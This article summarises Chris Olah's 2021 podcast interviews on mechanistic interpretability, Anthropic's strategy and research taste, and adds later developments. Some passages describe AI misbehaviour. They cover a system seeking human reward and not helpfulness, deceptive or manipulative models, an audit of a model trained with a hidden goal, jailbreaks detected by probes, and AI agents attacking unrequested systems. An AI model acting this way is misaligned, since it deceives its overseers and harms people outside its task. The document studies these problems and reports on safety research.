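# Chris Olah's 2021 80,000 Hours interviews on interpretability and research without a degree

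## The two interviews and why Olah wanted to look inside neural networks

In August 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released two long interviews with Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who has no university degree. In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Olah specialises in interpretability, the study of how such programs work. The first interview is mostly about that research and the second mostly about his career.

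80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to help with the world's most pressing problems. Two Oxford students started it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life, counted as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. It has ranked the arrival of powerful AI as its top problem since 2016. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Olah in both episodes, was then its head of research. Many listeners were deciding what to do with their careers, and a good number already followed Olah online.

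80,000 Hours released episode #107, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, on 4 August. Episode #108, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, followed on 11 August and covers leaving university, finding work without credentials, choosing problems and explaining ideas well. Olah had never done a podcast before. He and Wiblin talked over several sessions, and the producer, Keiran Harris, edited the recordings into two episodes.

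Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. He left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, an AI company that had 17 staff and no office when he spoke to Wiblin.

### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which researchers call neurons. In a network that recognises images, the numbers that go in at one end are the colours of each point in a photograph. The neurons sit in layers. Each one takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each of them by a weight (a number that sets how strongly that connection counts) and adds up the results. A high total makes the neuron "fire", which means that it passes a high number on. Under one common rule a total below zero makes it pass on nothing, so that a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and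 weights w₁, w₂, … puts out

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is one more adjustable number. Through a positive weight one neuron excites another, and through a negative weight it inhibits it. The last layer has a number for each possible answer, say each breed of dog, and the highest number wins.

A neural network's weights start out random, and no person chooses their final values. A training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this millions of times with different examples. Wiblin said in the interview that learning determines which neurons connect to which. Olah corrected him, explaining that the connections usually stay the same and training changes the weights. The distinction matters for Olah's research because he reads the weights. The largest language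 models of 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters, most of them weights, and a person could spend a lifetime looking at the bare list and learn very little.

Olah is puzzled that people can train neural networks to do things no one knows how to program directly, such as translating text well or sorting photographs by what is in them, without understanding how the trained networks work. If an alien organism with such abilities landed on Earth, he says, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it. He thinks neural networks call for the same reaction, and asks, "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??" By 2021 he had worked on this question for about seven years, on and off, and had settled on studying what single neurons respond to and how small circuits of them fit together.

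Olah wants to understand neural networks partly for safety and partly because he is intensely curious about how they work. Even if AI were safe and people lived happily, he would find it rather sad if they no longer understood the world they lived in.

### What testing cannot settle

When Wiblin asks how he thinks about the safety problem, Olah declines to offer a theory. Looking back, he finds he has been wrong too often to put much trust in theories worked out in advance, and he would rather examine the systems and see how they are unsafe. His case for interpretability therefore doesn't depend on any particular forecast of how AI goes wrong.

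Olah's argument begins with the limits of testing. Developers test a network by running it on examples, so they learn only how it behaves on those in their datasets and any others someone thought to try. Once the network is used in ways that affect people's lives, it will encounter cases nobody tested.

Good results also don't show why a network did well. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, so they may disagree on inputs unlike the tests. One of them might rely on an unnoticed bias in the data. Olah's more worrying example is a system whose underlying algorithm seeks reward from people, when its developers wanted it to help people. The developers see no difference as long as helping earns the reward.

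Olah pointed to a small-scale version of the problem in some language models of the time, which answered a question wrongly in one context but correctly when the user put it differently. The models had the ability, but users didn't benefit from it in the first context. When Wiblin couldn't recall the technical name for trouble caused by changed circumstances, Olah supplied it, "distributional shift". He thought the term understated the worry because it sounded like a narrow matter of robustness, whereas he was concerned about a capable system pursuing something other than what its users want.

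Researchers can't write tests for problems no one has thought of. Olah's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. He and his colleagues found neurons in it that respond to signs of pregnancy, parenthood, mental illness and each religion, with one for almost every trait on which American law forbids discrimination. Machine learning researchers were already watching for bias by race and gender, but bias against parents was not an obvious thing to look for. A neuron that responds to pregnancy doesn't show that CLIP treats pregnant women any worse, and Olah doesn't claim it does, but looking inside the model gave the researchers more things to check. They also found that about 5% of the model's last layer had to do with geography, which Olah says he would not have guessed "in a hundred years".

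In 2021, this was still an argument about what interpretability might do. Wiblin asked whether the research had ever made a system work better or helped someone foresee and prevent a failure. Olah said it had revealed some concerns, but he knew of no compelling case where someone had then fixed one. He was partly glad of this, because it meant the findings weren't making models more powerful.

### A ladder of success

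Later Wiblin asks for a concrete story in which interpretability prevents a failure, and Olah gives several, each assuming the research has gone less well than in the one before.

In the best of them, people understand everything that goes on inside a transformative AI system, one powerful enough to change society on a very large scale, and can be confident that it isn't lying to or manipulating them. Olah plainly loves an even better version, called microscope AI, in which people study what the network has learned about the world and become smarter themselves. He grants that this would be harder to achieve than an AI that acts or gives advice, and probably less competitive.

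If that is too much to hope for, researchers might still understand one part of the system that matters for safety. They could follow its social reasoning well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative right now, even if they couldn't account for the whole model.

Failing that, they might have a method that catches problems with some probability but isn't guaranteed to catch them all, even within one class. Olah compares this to a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot, because developers who discover that a system is bad can throw it away and start again. Suppose half of all newly built systems are unsafe, and the method catches four in five unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm. Out of ten systems, it would stop four and pass six, one of them unsafe. The chance that a system is unsafe would therefore be one in two before the check and one in six after passing it.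 This only works if the developers really do start again. If they keep adjusting the same system until the method stops flagging it, they may just have made the problem undetectable by that method.

In the least optimistic case, researchers can't count on finding the problems in the final, most powerful system. But they can look for problems in the weaker systems that come before it and see how often those problems occur, which helps society judge how risky later systems are likely to be.

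Wiblin objects that some people expect a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that a single missed error could be catastrophic. Finding 80% of the problems won't reassure them much. Olah answers that he still hopes to catch everything. He adds that even people who expect a fast take-off should want society to be better calibrated about the danger, unless they expect a very, very fast one. Holding back a transformative system would require many parties to coordinate, which he thinks is really hard when the problem is completely abstract. Examples of a real system being manipulative or treacherous would help, even if the system were weak. This seems right as a defence of the lowest rung, provided that weak systems go wrong in something like the ways strong ones will. It does little to support the mulligan, which is useful only if there is time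 to try again.

### Why a safety company would build large models

Researchers need access to the models that matter at every level of this work. Olah said that Anthropic would train large models itself and study how to make them reliable, interpretable and steerable, on a computing cluster that cost tens of millions of dollars a year. 80,000 Hours introduced Anthropic as a new $100 million research company. Jaan Tallinn, a funder with a strong interest in AI safety, had led its first large investment round. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its charter allows it to put a stated mission ahead of shareholder returns.

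Wiblin raised the concern that if large models are the dangerous ones, a company that builds them may bring the danger closer. Olah said he had a lot of sympathy for this concern, and answered with what he called one primary argument and two secondary ones.

The main argument for having one company both train large models and research their safety starts from the claim that larger models are coming anyway, "short of something really dramatic happening". Larger models also differ in kind from smaller ones. Nobody could have discovered the wrong answers described above by studying small language models, because those struggle to say anything coherent. Researchers can't simply extrapolate from small models either. Overall error falls remarkably smoothly as models grow, but skill at a particular task, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can jump suddenly from almost nothing. The most valuable safety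 research therefore has to use large models, and people who wait for somebody else's will be late. Olah put the delay at one to three years. A safety team inside a company that trains such models, but not working closely with the people who train them, might lose a year or perhaps only six months. An academic group with a couple of graphics processors would be much further behind. Such groups need both money and know-how, because the models are so unwieldy that ordinary software tools fail on them, and the people who can run them are mostly the people who built them.

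Olah's next argument is for people who think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is bad for the world however careful its developers are. He doesn't believe this, but if it were true, the right response would be a dramatic slowdown, maybe a moratorium on models above a certain size. He doubts that governments or companies would agree to one without compelling evidence that large models are dangerous, and he doesn't see how anyone could get that evidence without working on large models.

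His last argument is that AI powerful enough to be a grave risk could also, if it did what people wanted, do a great deal about factory farming, global poverty, neglected diseases and climate change. Missing that chance might be an equally great failure. Wiblin restated this as trading one existential risk against others, such as nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, and Olah insisted on also counting harms happening now.

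Wiblin kept pressing, saying that whether Anthropic does more good than harm is an empirical question about how much it speeds up large models and how much safer it makes them. Olah replied that he doesn't regard more capable AI as harmful in itself, but fears a race in which companies cut corners. He compared a lab that spends 5% of its effort on safety with one that spends 50%. If access to the largest models also makes the second lab's safety work 20 times as effective, it gets 200 times as much safety from the same total effort. Olah made up these figures on the spot to illustrate his reasoning, and the factor of 20, which he said mattered most to him, has the least support. Another weakness is that every lab can use the premise that large models are coming anyway, and each new lab that does so makes it a little truer. Olah came close to conceding this. He said the computing power behind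 the largest models was doubling about every three and a half months, and that the trend gets a bit stronger whenever people see others using more of it. He was also recruiting at the time, and went on to describe Anthropic's vacancies at some length.

Five years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to slow down. He was persuaded partly by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This was the kind of evidence Olah called for in his second argument, though it came from watching models rather than looking inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and still thought a leading company could move the others towards safer practice, but he granted Wiblin's point that "being ahead also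 accelerates the field".

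## Working out what part of a neural network does

Olah tried several other methods before he settled on studying networks neuron by neuron. One used topology, the mathematics of shapes that bend and stretch, to describe what a network does to its data, but this worked only for trivial systems. Another compressed the activity of a whole layer into a few dimensions, which also didn't work very well for him. He told 80,000 Hours that the neuron-by-neuron approach is "almost stupidly simple". He calls it mechanistic interpretability because he treats the network as a mechanism and tries to find out what makes it work.

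In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) asks his audience to imagine a program with variables named is_line, is_curve and is_dog, but with question marks in place of their definitions. In a neural network, the weights supply the definitions, but people can't interpret a weight unless they know what the neurons at either end of it respond to. Researchers often look at the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, but they hardly ever look at the weights in deeper layers.

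### Learning what a neuron responds to

Olah tries to examine a network before guessing what it contains. Many researchers decide in advance what to look for, such as a distinction between nouns and adjectives. They may well find it, but they will miss whatever they didn't think of. Olah's team came across neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch of the image and smoothness on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" make sense in hindsight, because an object in focus against a blurred background produces that kind of boundary. But Olah had never heard anyone predict them.

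The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that make it fire most strongly. But if most of the dogs in the photographs are standing on grass, a dog neuron and a grass neuron will fire most strongly for mostly the same photographs. So Olah also uses feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that makes the neuron fire strongly. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change at each point would affect the neuron's firing, makes the changes that increase it, and repeats. This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image shows what causes the neuron to fire rather than what happens to appear alongside the cause.

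Many people will recognise the style of these images from DeepDream, a 2015 Google project that Olah helped to launch. Neuroscientists wrote to ask whether it could explain what people see on drugs. Olah has a more mundane explanation for the lurid colours. The image shows the most extreme version of what the neuron responds to, and a line detector, for example, fires more when the two sides of the line differ in colour, whatever the colours are. Developers also often shift the hues of training images at random, which makes the network less sensitive to particular colours.

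Olah uses the images partly as names, since a picture of a car is easier to remember than "mixed4c:447". In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that a feature visualization gives some evidence of what a neuron does, but not conclusive evidence.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) offers stronger evidence from seven tests of one family of neurons that seem to detect curves. The neurons are in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Feature visualizations and the search through photographs both produced curves. The neurons fired at curves the researchers had drawn, but only near the expected angle, and they did not fire strongly at straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing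 and the neuron for the next angle started.

The other tests used circuits. A circuit is a group of features, the things neurons respond to, and the weights that connect them. Each curve detector has positive weights from smaller curve detectors that lie along its curve at a similar angle, and negative weights from those at the opposite angle, so it fires when many short pieces of curve line up. Detectors for circles and spirals in the next layer use its output, as would be expected if it detects curves.

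The last test was to build the circuit by hand. Olah started with a network whose weights were all zero and filled them in according to the team's account of how curve detection works. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that these artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and angles, though they handled colour and texture less well. Olah told Wiblin that a hand-made circuit can also be spliced into the original network to replace the part it copies. A wrong theory would be unlikely to pass this test, but passing it still leaves some room for surprises, because the original circuit has many small weights whose role the team didn't understand, and *Zoom In* doesn't rule out that something other than curves occasionally makes the neurons fire.

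### A circuit for dog heads

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah tells Wiblin about a circuit he calls beautiful, which recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces.

Two mirrored pathways run through three layers of the network, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step a pathway builds a more complete head from the parts before it, and inhibits the other pathway. Then both pathways excite the same later neurons, which respond to a head facing either way. A much simplified version shows the logic. If l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, then

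left = max(0, l − r), right = max(0, r − l), head = left + right.

The result is 3 if l = 3 and r = 0, or if l = 0 and r = 3. If both are 3, the two sides cancel and the result is 0. The real circuit is less clean, but it has some of this either-or behavior.

The positions matter too. A neuron for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, and where the two pathways merge, the weights extend in different directions so that the snouts end up in the same place. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training hadn't produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that fires at any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also found routes that bypass the left and right pathways and reach the final neurons more directly. In 2020 they planned to test their account by editing the weights but had not yet done so, so the evidence for it was weaker than for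 the curve detectors.

### Neurons that read

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, contains a kind of neuron that researchers had previously seen only in people. Neuroscientists had found a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Olah found it very tempting to call these concepts, but was nervous about doing so.

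The geography neurons that had surprised Olah respond to more than place names. One covers most of the northern hemisphere and responds to conifers, deer and bears. Olah guesses that they form because people write different captions in different places, and a photograph from Canada is more likely to come with a mention of maple syrup. OpenAI reported some ugly associations, such as a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The company also described a case where the method failed. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of neurons that would explain it.

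CLIP's neurons respond to writing, so the team could predict a way to fool it. They stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Dollar signs, which excite a neuron for finance, got it to label a dog as a piggy bank. Olah thought some people overstated this as a safety problem, and that it might have an easy fix. CLIP had to choose one label for a picture containing both an apple and a word, and better-worded labels made the trick much less effective. Researchers who study neurons can easily fool themselves, so Olah valued that a claim about the inside of the model had led to a concrete prediction about its behaviour.

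### Anatomy before measurement

Olah approaches neural networks as a naturalist approaches animals. He compares his work to early anatomy and to the first look at cells through a microscope. People sometimes ask him whether his work is scientific when so many of its results are pictures. He answers that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and a very important one.

Olah distrusts summary statistics in particular. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets that have the same means and standard deviations but look completely different when plotted. A neural network is far more complex than a few dozen points, so reducing it to one number before looking at it loses almost everything important. He says that five numbers could describe a car, but nobody could build one from them.

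Interpretability researchers from machine learning tend to want a metric that scores how interpretable a system is. Those from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, want to run user studies to see whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do. Olah thinks both approaches are reasonable, and that a user study may be the best test available for some methods, such as saliency maps. These highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer, and user studies suit them because "mattered" is very hard to define rigorously. But an explanation can be helpful and still be false, and Olah himself wants to know whether a statement about a network is true and whether an experiment could show it to be false.

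Olah takes this lack of agreement as a sign that interpretability has no paradigm yet. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for a field's shared sense of which questions matter and what counts as an answer. Olah credits Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind, with the idea of applying it to interpretability. On Kuhn's account, early students of electricity split into schools that focused on different phenomena, such as the repulsion between charges or the flow of current. Olah proposes that interpretability focus on features and the connections between them. A colleague he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit", and he studied such small pieces so carefully partly to produce results that even someone with that view would have to accept.

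Universality is the conjecture that different networks learn the same features and circuits. It matters to Olah because studying networks would otherwise be much less interesting, as anatomy would be if no two species had the same organs. When Wiblin suggested that the similarities might come from training every network on the same cats and dogs, Olah pointed to networks trained on buildings and scenes, which develop many of the same features in their early layers and different ones later on. He told Wiblin that different networks end up "literally learning the same weights". *Zoom In* is more careful. It reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, but calls this evidence anecdotal and says that nobody had yet compared networks systematically. It has less evidence for universal circuits, which Olah finds more remarkable, than for universal features.

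### Fifty thousand weights out of hundreds of billions

The objection that scared Olah most was scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood, the curve circuit, had about 50,000 parameters. A language model with 200 billion parameters is four million times that size.

Olah's most concrete reply is that networks contain repeated structures. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors that are rotated copies of one another, with weights rotated to match. Someone who understands one of them more or less understands them all, and the same is true of many of the neurons they are built from. This made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler to understand. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found other families whose members differ in size or colour. They also trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated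 copies. It was terrible at recognising images, but it learned curve detectors and several other families they knew from InceptionV1.

Understanding the curve circuit already relied on this 50-fold saving, so one can't count it again towards the factor of four million. The saving also shrinks deeper in the network, where rotated copies become rarer and mirror-image pairs, which only halve the work, become more common. The copies are sometimes inexact, so a researcher who treats them as identical may miss an exception. Language also has no obvious equivalent of rotating a curve.

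Olah also replied that better models often seem to have crisper features, so a larger network may be easier to understand neuron for neuron. He suggested that researchers might find structures larger than circuits, much as tissues are larger than cells, and use them to decide where to look closely. If the stakes were high enough, he said, society could also put 1,000 people to work auditing networks. Wiblin suggested having AI systems do it, which Olah considered a good fallback but not his favourite option. He liked the idea of humans understanding things, and he worried about combining immature ideas from AI alignment with immature ideas about circuits. Overall he was more than 50% optimistic, but added that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

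Olah thinks artificial neural networks have big advantages over brains as objects of study, though he agrees it is a real concern that vastly more people have worked on the brain for decades without understanding it. A neuroscientist can record a few neurons for a limited time, whereas he can record how every neuron in a network responds to any image. He also knows the exact strength of every connection. An image network applies the same detector at every position in the picture, so it may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than a comparable piece of brain.

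### Neurons with several jobs

Some neurons have several unrelated meanings, a property called polysemanticity. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and feature visualization shows that it isn't responding to anything these have in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, so nobody can read it as a line of code.

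*Zoom In* describes one way such neurons arise. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, and thought it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons.

The geometry is easiest to see with five features and two neurons. The two neurons' outputs are coordinates on a flat sheet, and each feature is an arrow from the centre, with the arrows 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a later neuron that reads along its arrow gets 1. A neuron that reads along either neighbouring arrow gets 0.31, and one that reads along either of the other two gets −0.81. A modest threshold removes the false readings. If several features are present together, the readings interfere, so the arrangement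 works only when features rarely coincide, as with cars and dogs. With more neurons, far more arrows can fit while barely overlapping.

Superposition threatens the whole method, because a feature could be spread across so many neurons that it hardly shows up in any one of them. Olah told Wiblin in 2021 that nobody knew whether the problem would go away in very large models. By 2023 he was saying that language models had much more superposition than image models, and that the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability for safety would depend on solving it.

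### What happened after 2021

The approach also worked on at least some mechanisms in language models. Olah had only just moved to these models when he spoke to Wiblin, and had worked out a couple of simple circuits in them. By his 2023 talk he could describe an important mechanism called the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. Induction heads seem to be a large part of how language models learn from the text in front of them, and the graph of the model's error has a visible bump at the point in training when they form.

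Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to address superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many more candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to InceptionV1, which Olah had studied earlier. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family, and it separated some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. It seems that some of the curve family had been in superposition, and that even the best-studied example of reading neurons one at a time had been incomplete.

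In 2025 Anthropic researchers used a related tool to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. This was the kind of test by intervention that *Zoom In* had called for, on a far larger system. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

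Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, entered the field because of Olah's work on image models and later worked for him at Anthropic. At first he thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a network, but by 2025 he had given up on that goal. He told 80,000 Hours that year that it "hasn't really panned out". He thinks models are too messy, and he doesn't expect anyone to understand one well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive. He doesn't think any other method will provide that guarantee either. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

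Nanda still counts several successes. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most did, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. In another project, researchers extracted a strategic idea from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught it to grandmasters. This is a small example of the microscope AI that Olah hoped for, though Nanda knows of no other case where people learned superhuman knowledge from a model in this way.

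Nanda has come to like probes, a tool he calls boring. A probe is a simple statistical test, trained on examples, that checks whether a particular idea is present in a model's internal activity. Nanda's team tried probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Even when a jailbreak worked, a probe could detect from the model's activity that the request was harmful, and it needed little enough computation to run every time someone used the model. Wiblin quoted a detection rate of 99.9%, but Nanda warned him not to be too impressed, because attackers had not yet had much chance to try to beat the probes.

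Probes differ greatly from what Olah had in mind, because someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A probe for harmful requests would never have revealed that CLIP represents geography. Probes suit dangers that people can already name, but do little about the unknown ones that concerned Olah.

More people joined the field, as Olah had hoped, though not quite as many as he imagined. Wiblin estimated that it had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. Researchers are also trying automation, which Olah wanted to keep as a fallback. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites work on an AI agent designed to explain the features that sparse autoencoders find, and a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating such agents.

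## Choosing problems, building skill and explaining results

Olah divides being a good researcher into taste and technique. Taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. Technique is skill in carrying out the work. It is easy to picture in a chemist handling vials and pipettes, but harder to see in machine learning because it consists of things like programming well, training models and using a code editor quickly. Olah told 80,000 Hours that taste is probably harder to develop, though he doesn't consider himself an expert on the subject.

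### Getting feedback on ideas

Taste is slow to learn because the only real test of a research idea is to carry it out. That often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. In January 2021 Olah published rough notes, *Research Taste Exercises*, with ways to get much more feedback, though of lower quality.

Olah thinks the most useful exercise is for a student to write down research ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The student then thinks about the ratings that seem wrong, discusses them with the mentor, and perhaps runs an experiment to settle the disagreement.

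Suppose a student rates three project ideas. They give 9 to designing a score for how interpretable a network is, 6 to looking for curve detectors in a network trained on medical scans, and 3 to finding out why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. Their mentor gives the same ideas 3, 6 and 8. The mentor explains that people don't agree on what an interpretability score should measure, and the student is persuaded. The student still thinks the cat and car neuron is a curiosity, so they spend three days checking whether its neighbours also have several unrelated meanings. If many do, the mentor was probably right to rate that idea highly. The student now has the mentor's opinion on all three ideas and one small result. Carrying out all three projects might have taken a year.

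This exercise may only teach the student to predict the mentor. Two researchers raised a version of this objection when Olah shared the exercises on Twitter. Christian Szegedy, lead author on the paper that introduced InceptionV1, said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov's only advice to junior researchers was not to listen to established ones, though he noticed that this could be a reason to ignore his own advice.

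Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas worked are around to recommend ignoring mentors, and people whose ideas failed mostly aren't. He also suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, though some would thrive. This is a fair reply, but it makes the last step of the exercise, testing a disagreement with the mentor, more important than it looks, because a student who never does this can't find out when the mentor is wrong.

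*TIGER* (2026) describes a similar exercise for a machine. It trains one model on a single researcher's ratings of candidate ideas, then uses that model to steer another towards ideas the researcher would like. The method aims only to copy the researcher's taste, but a student presumably wants more.

Some of Olah's other exercises depend less on one person's opinion. When somebody else publishes an idea the student once had, the student can compare the results with what they expected. This can be uncomfortable, but it shows how the idea turned out without the student having to test it. Students can also ask the researchers around them how they pick problems, or read about why some past scientists pursued directions their contemporaries ignored. They can also write down how their own research community has been wrong in the last few years, and the best case for a neighbouring school of thought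 that disagrees with it.

Olah also warns against waiting for the perfect problem before doing any research. Developing taste takes close contact with the work, so he suggests helping with someone else's project. Other researchers do the opposite and stick with the first problem they happened to work on. He advises them to take a week or two every year or two to ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch. PhD students sometimes change their interests into something their advisor will accept, which tends to produce compromises instead of good ideas. He suggests they either move to another group or temporarily adopt the group's interests and try to exercise good taste within them.

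### Learning technique

Olah recommends learning technique by working closely with people who have it, above all through pair programming, in which two people write code together. This passes on a lot of technique that is hard to put into words. Wiblin noted that people who do physical work can watch one another, while office workers rarely see how a colleague uses a computer. Olah agreed, and added that pairs can often solve a problem faster. Two of Google's best-known engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, program together all the time.

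In the other interview, a listener asked how to get better at understanding neural networks. Olah mainly recommended practice, such as building up a library of circuits that one understands well. He also suggested inventing toy problems and asking, "How would I implement this behavior in a neural network with this architecture?" He often does this when he can't sleep.

A small problem of this sort is to combine two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. A neuron that should fire only when both are present is easy to make:

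max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

A neuron that puts out 1 when either or both are present is harder. No single neuron of this type can do it, because weights that give 1 for each input alone give at least 2 for both together. Two neurons can. The first fires only when neither input is present, and the second puts out 1 unless the first inhibits it:

n = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), output = max(0, 1 − n).

Someone who has worked this out knows one reason a network might use inhibition, and may recognise the pattern in real weights.

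Olah also recommends basic data visualization skills. A network contains so much data that a researcher who can't lay it out and browse through it will fall back on summary statistics, which Olah distrusts.

### Research as a market

Olah finds it helpful to think of research as a market. Researchers invest their time in ideas, and they get some reward if an idea works and nobody else gets there first. If they work on what everyone agrees is important, the result would probably have arrived anyway, and they make it arrive a little sooner. Olah considers even a week or a month valuable if the result matters. Researchers can also try to beat the market by working on something that others undervalue, which he tries to do much of the time.

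An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of neglected projects. Suppose that joining a popular project brings its result forward by one month. A neglected project of equal value would otherwise wait ten years, and a researcher who starts it now has a one in ten chance of success. Starting it now brings the result forward by 12 months on average, so the neglected project looks 12 times better. But if the true chance is one in 200, the average falls to about 18 days and the popular project is better. The case for the neglected project depends on a probability that the researcher has to guess, and people who are excited about an idea tend to guess high.

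Wiblin made much the same objection, that an idea may be neglected because people rightly concluded it is too hard or wouldn't matter if it worked.

Olah gives two reasons why someone might still find a good problem that other researchers have neglected. One is caring about something that others don't, such as safety or animal welfare. This is the safer reason, because others may be right about the problem's difficulty and simply want something else. The other is having an insight that few people share, which requires the researcher to believe that most others are wrong or haven't looked.

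Olah's notes suggest some checks for telling an insight from an error, though he offers no rule. A researcher should be able to state the strongest version of the majority's view, since anyone who can't probably doesn't know why the idea is neglected. The insight should also predict something that the majority wouldn't expect, preferably something easy to test. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested looking for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if solving it won't sound impressive.

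Olah bet that people can understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand was a good test of whether anyone could understand even a small part of one, but it gave little evidence about whether the method would work on a whole language model. He told Wiblin he thought he had found something very valuable in interpretability, but admitted that this was not yet settled.

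### Taste when AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now do much of what Olah calls technique. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that doing research well matters only if the research is worth doing, so taste becomes more important as agents take on more of the work. It is less clear whether taste will remain a human advantage.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from technique much as Olah does. An AI model proposed experiments on a fixed research problem and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it was 2.25 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (uncertainty range 1.16 to 4.29). So models already seem to have good taste in experiments.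 However, somebody else had chosen the problems, and the tasks gave quick feedback, whereas Olah thinks taste is hard to learn where feedback is slow.

Zhong and colleagues tested the choice of ideas more directly. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas through 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often identified the same problems as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

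When experts rated proposals without knowing where they came from, the ones that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were apparently weak ideas rather than good ones the field had overlooked. A low match isn't necessarily bad, though, since a researcher who chooses problems better than the field does will also disagree with it. The experts may also share their field's blind spots, and the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which were far from the strongest available in 2026.

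*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge ideas, using citations as a signal of what the research community values. This is useful for guessing which ideas will become popular, but less obviously useful for finding ones that a community wrongly ignores.

### Research debt

Olah's interest in explanation predates his advice on taste. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers adds stones to the top, which makes the climb longer for the next. Many people are proud of how hard the climb is, but Olah thinks much of the difficulty is unnecessary and comes from poor explanations, bad notation and definitions, and ideas that nobody has finished thinking through.

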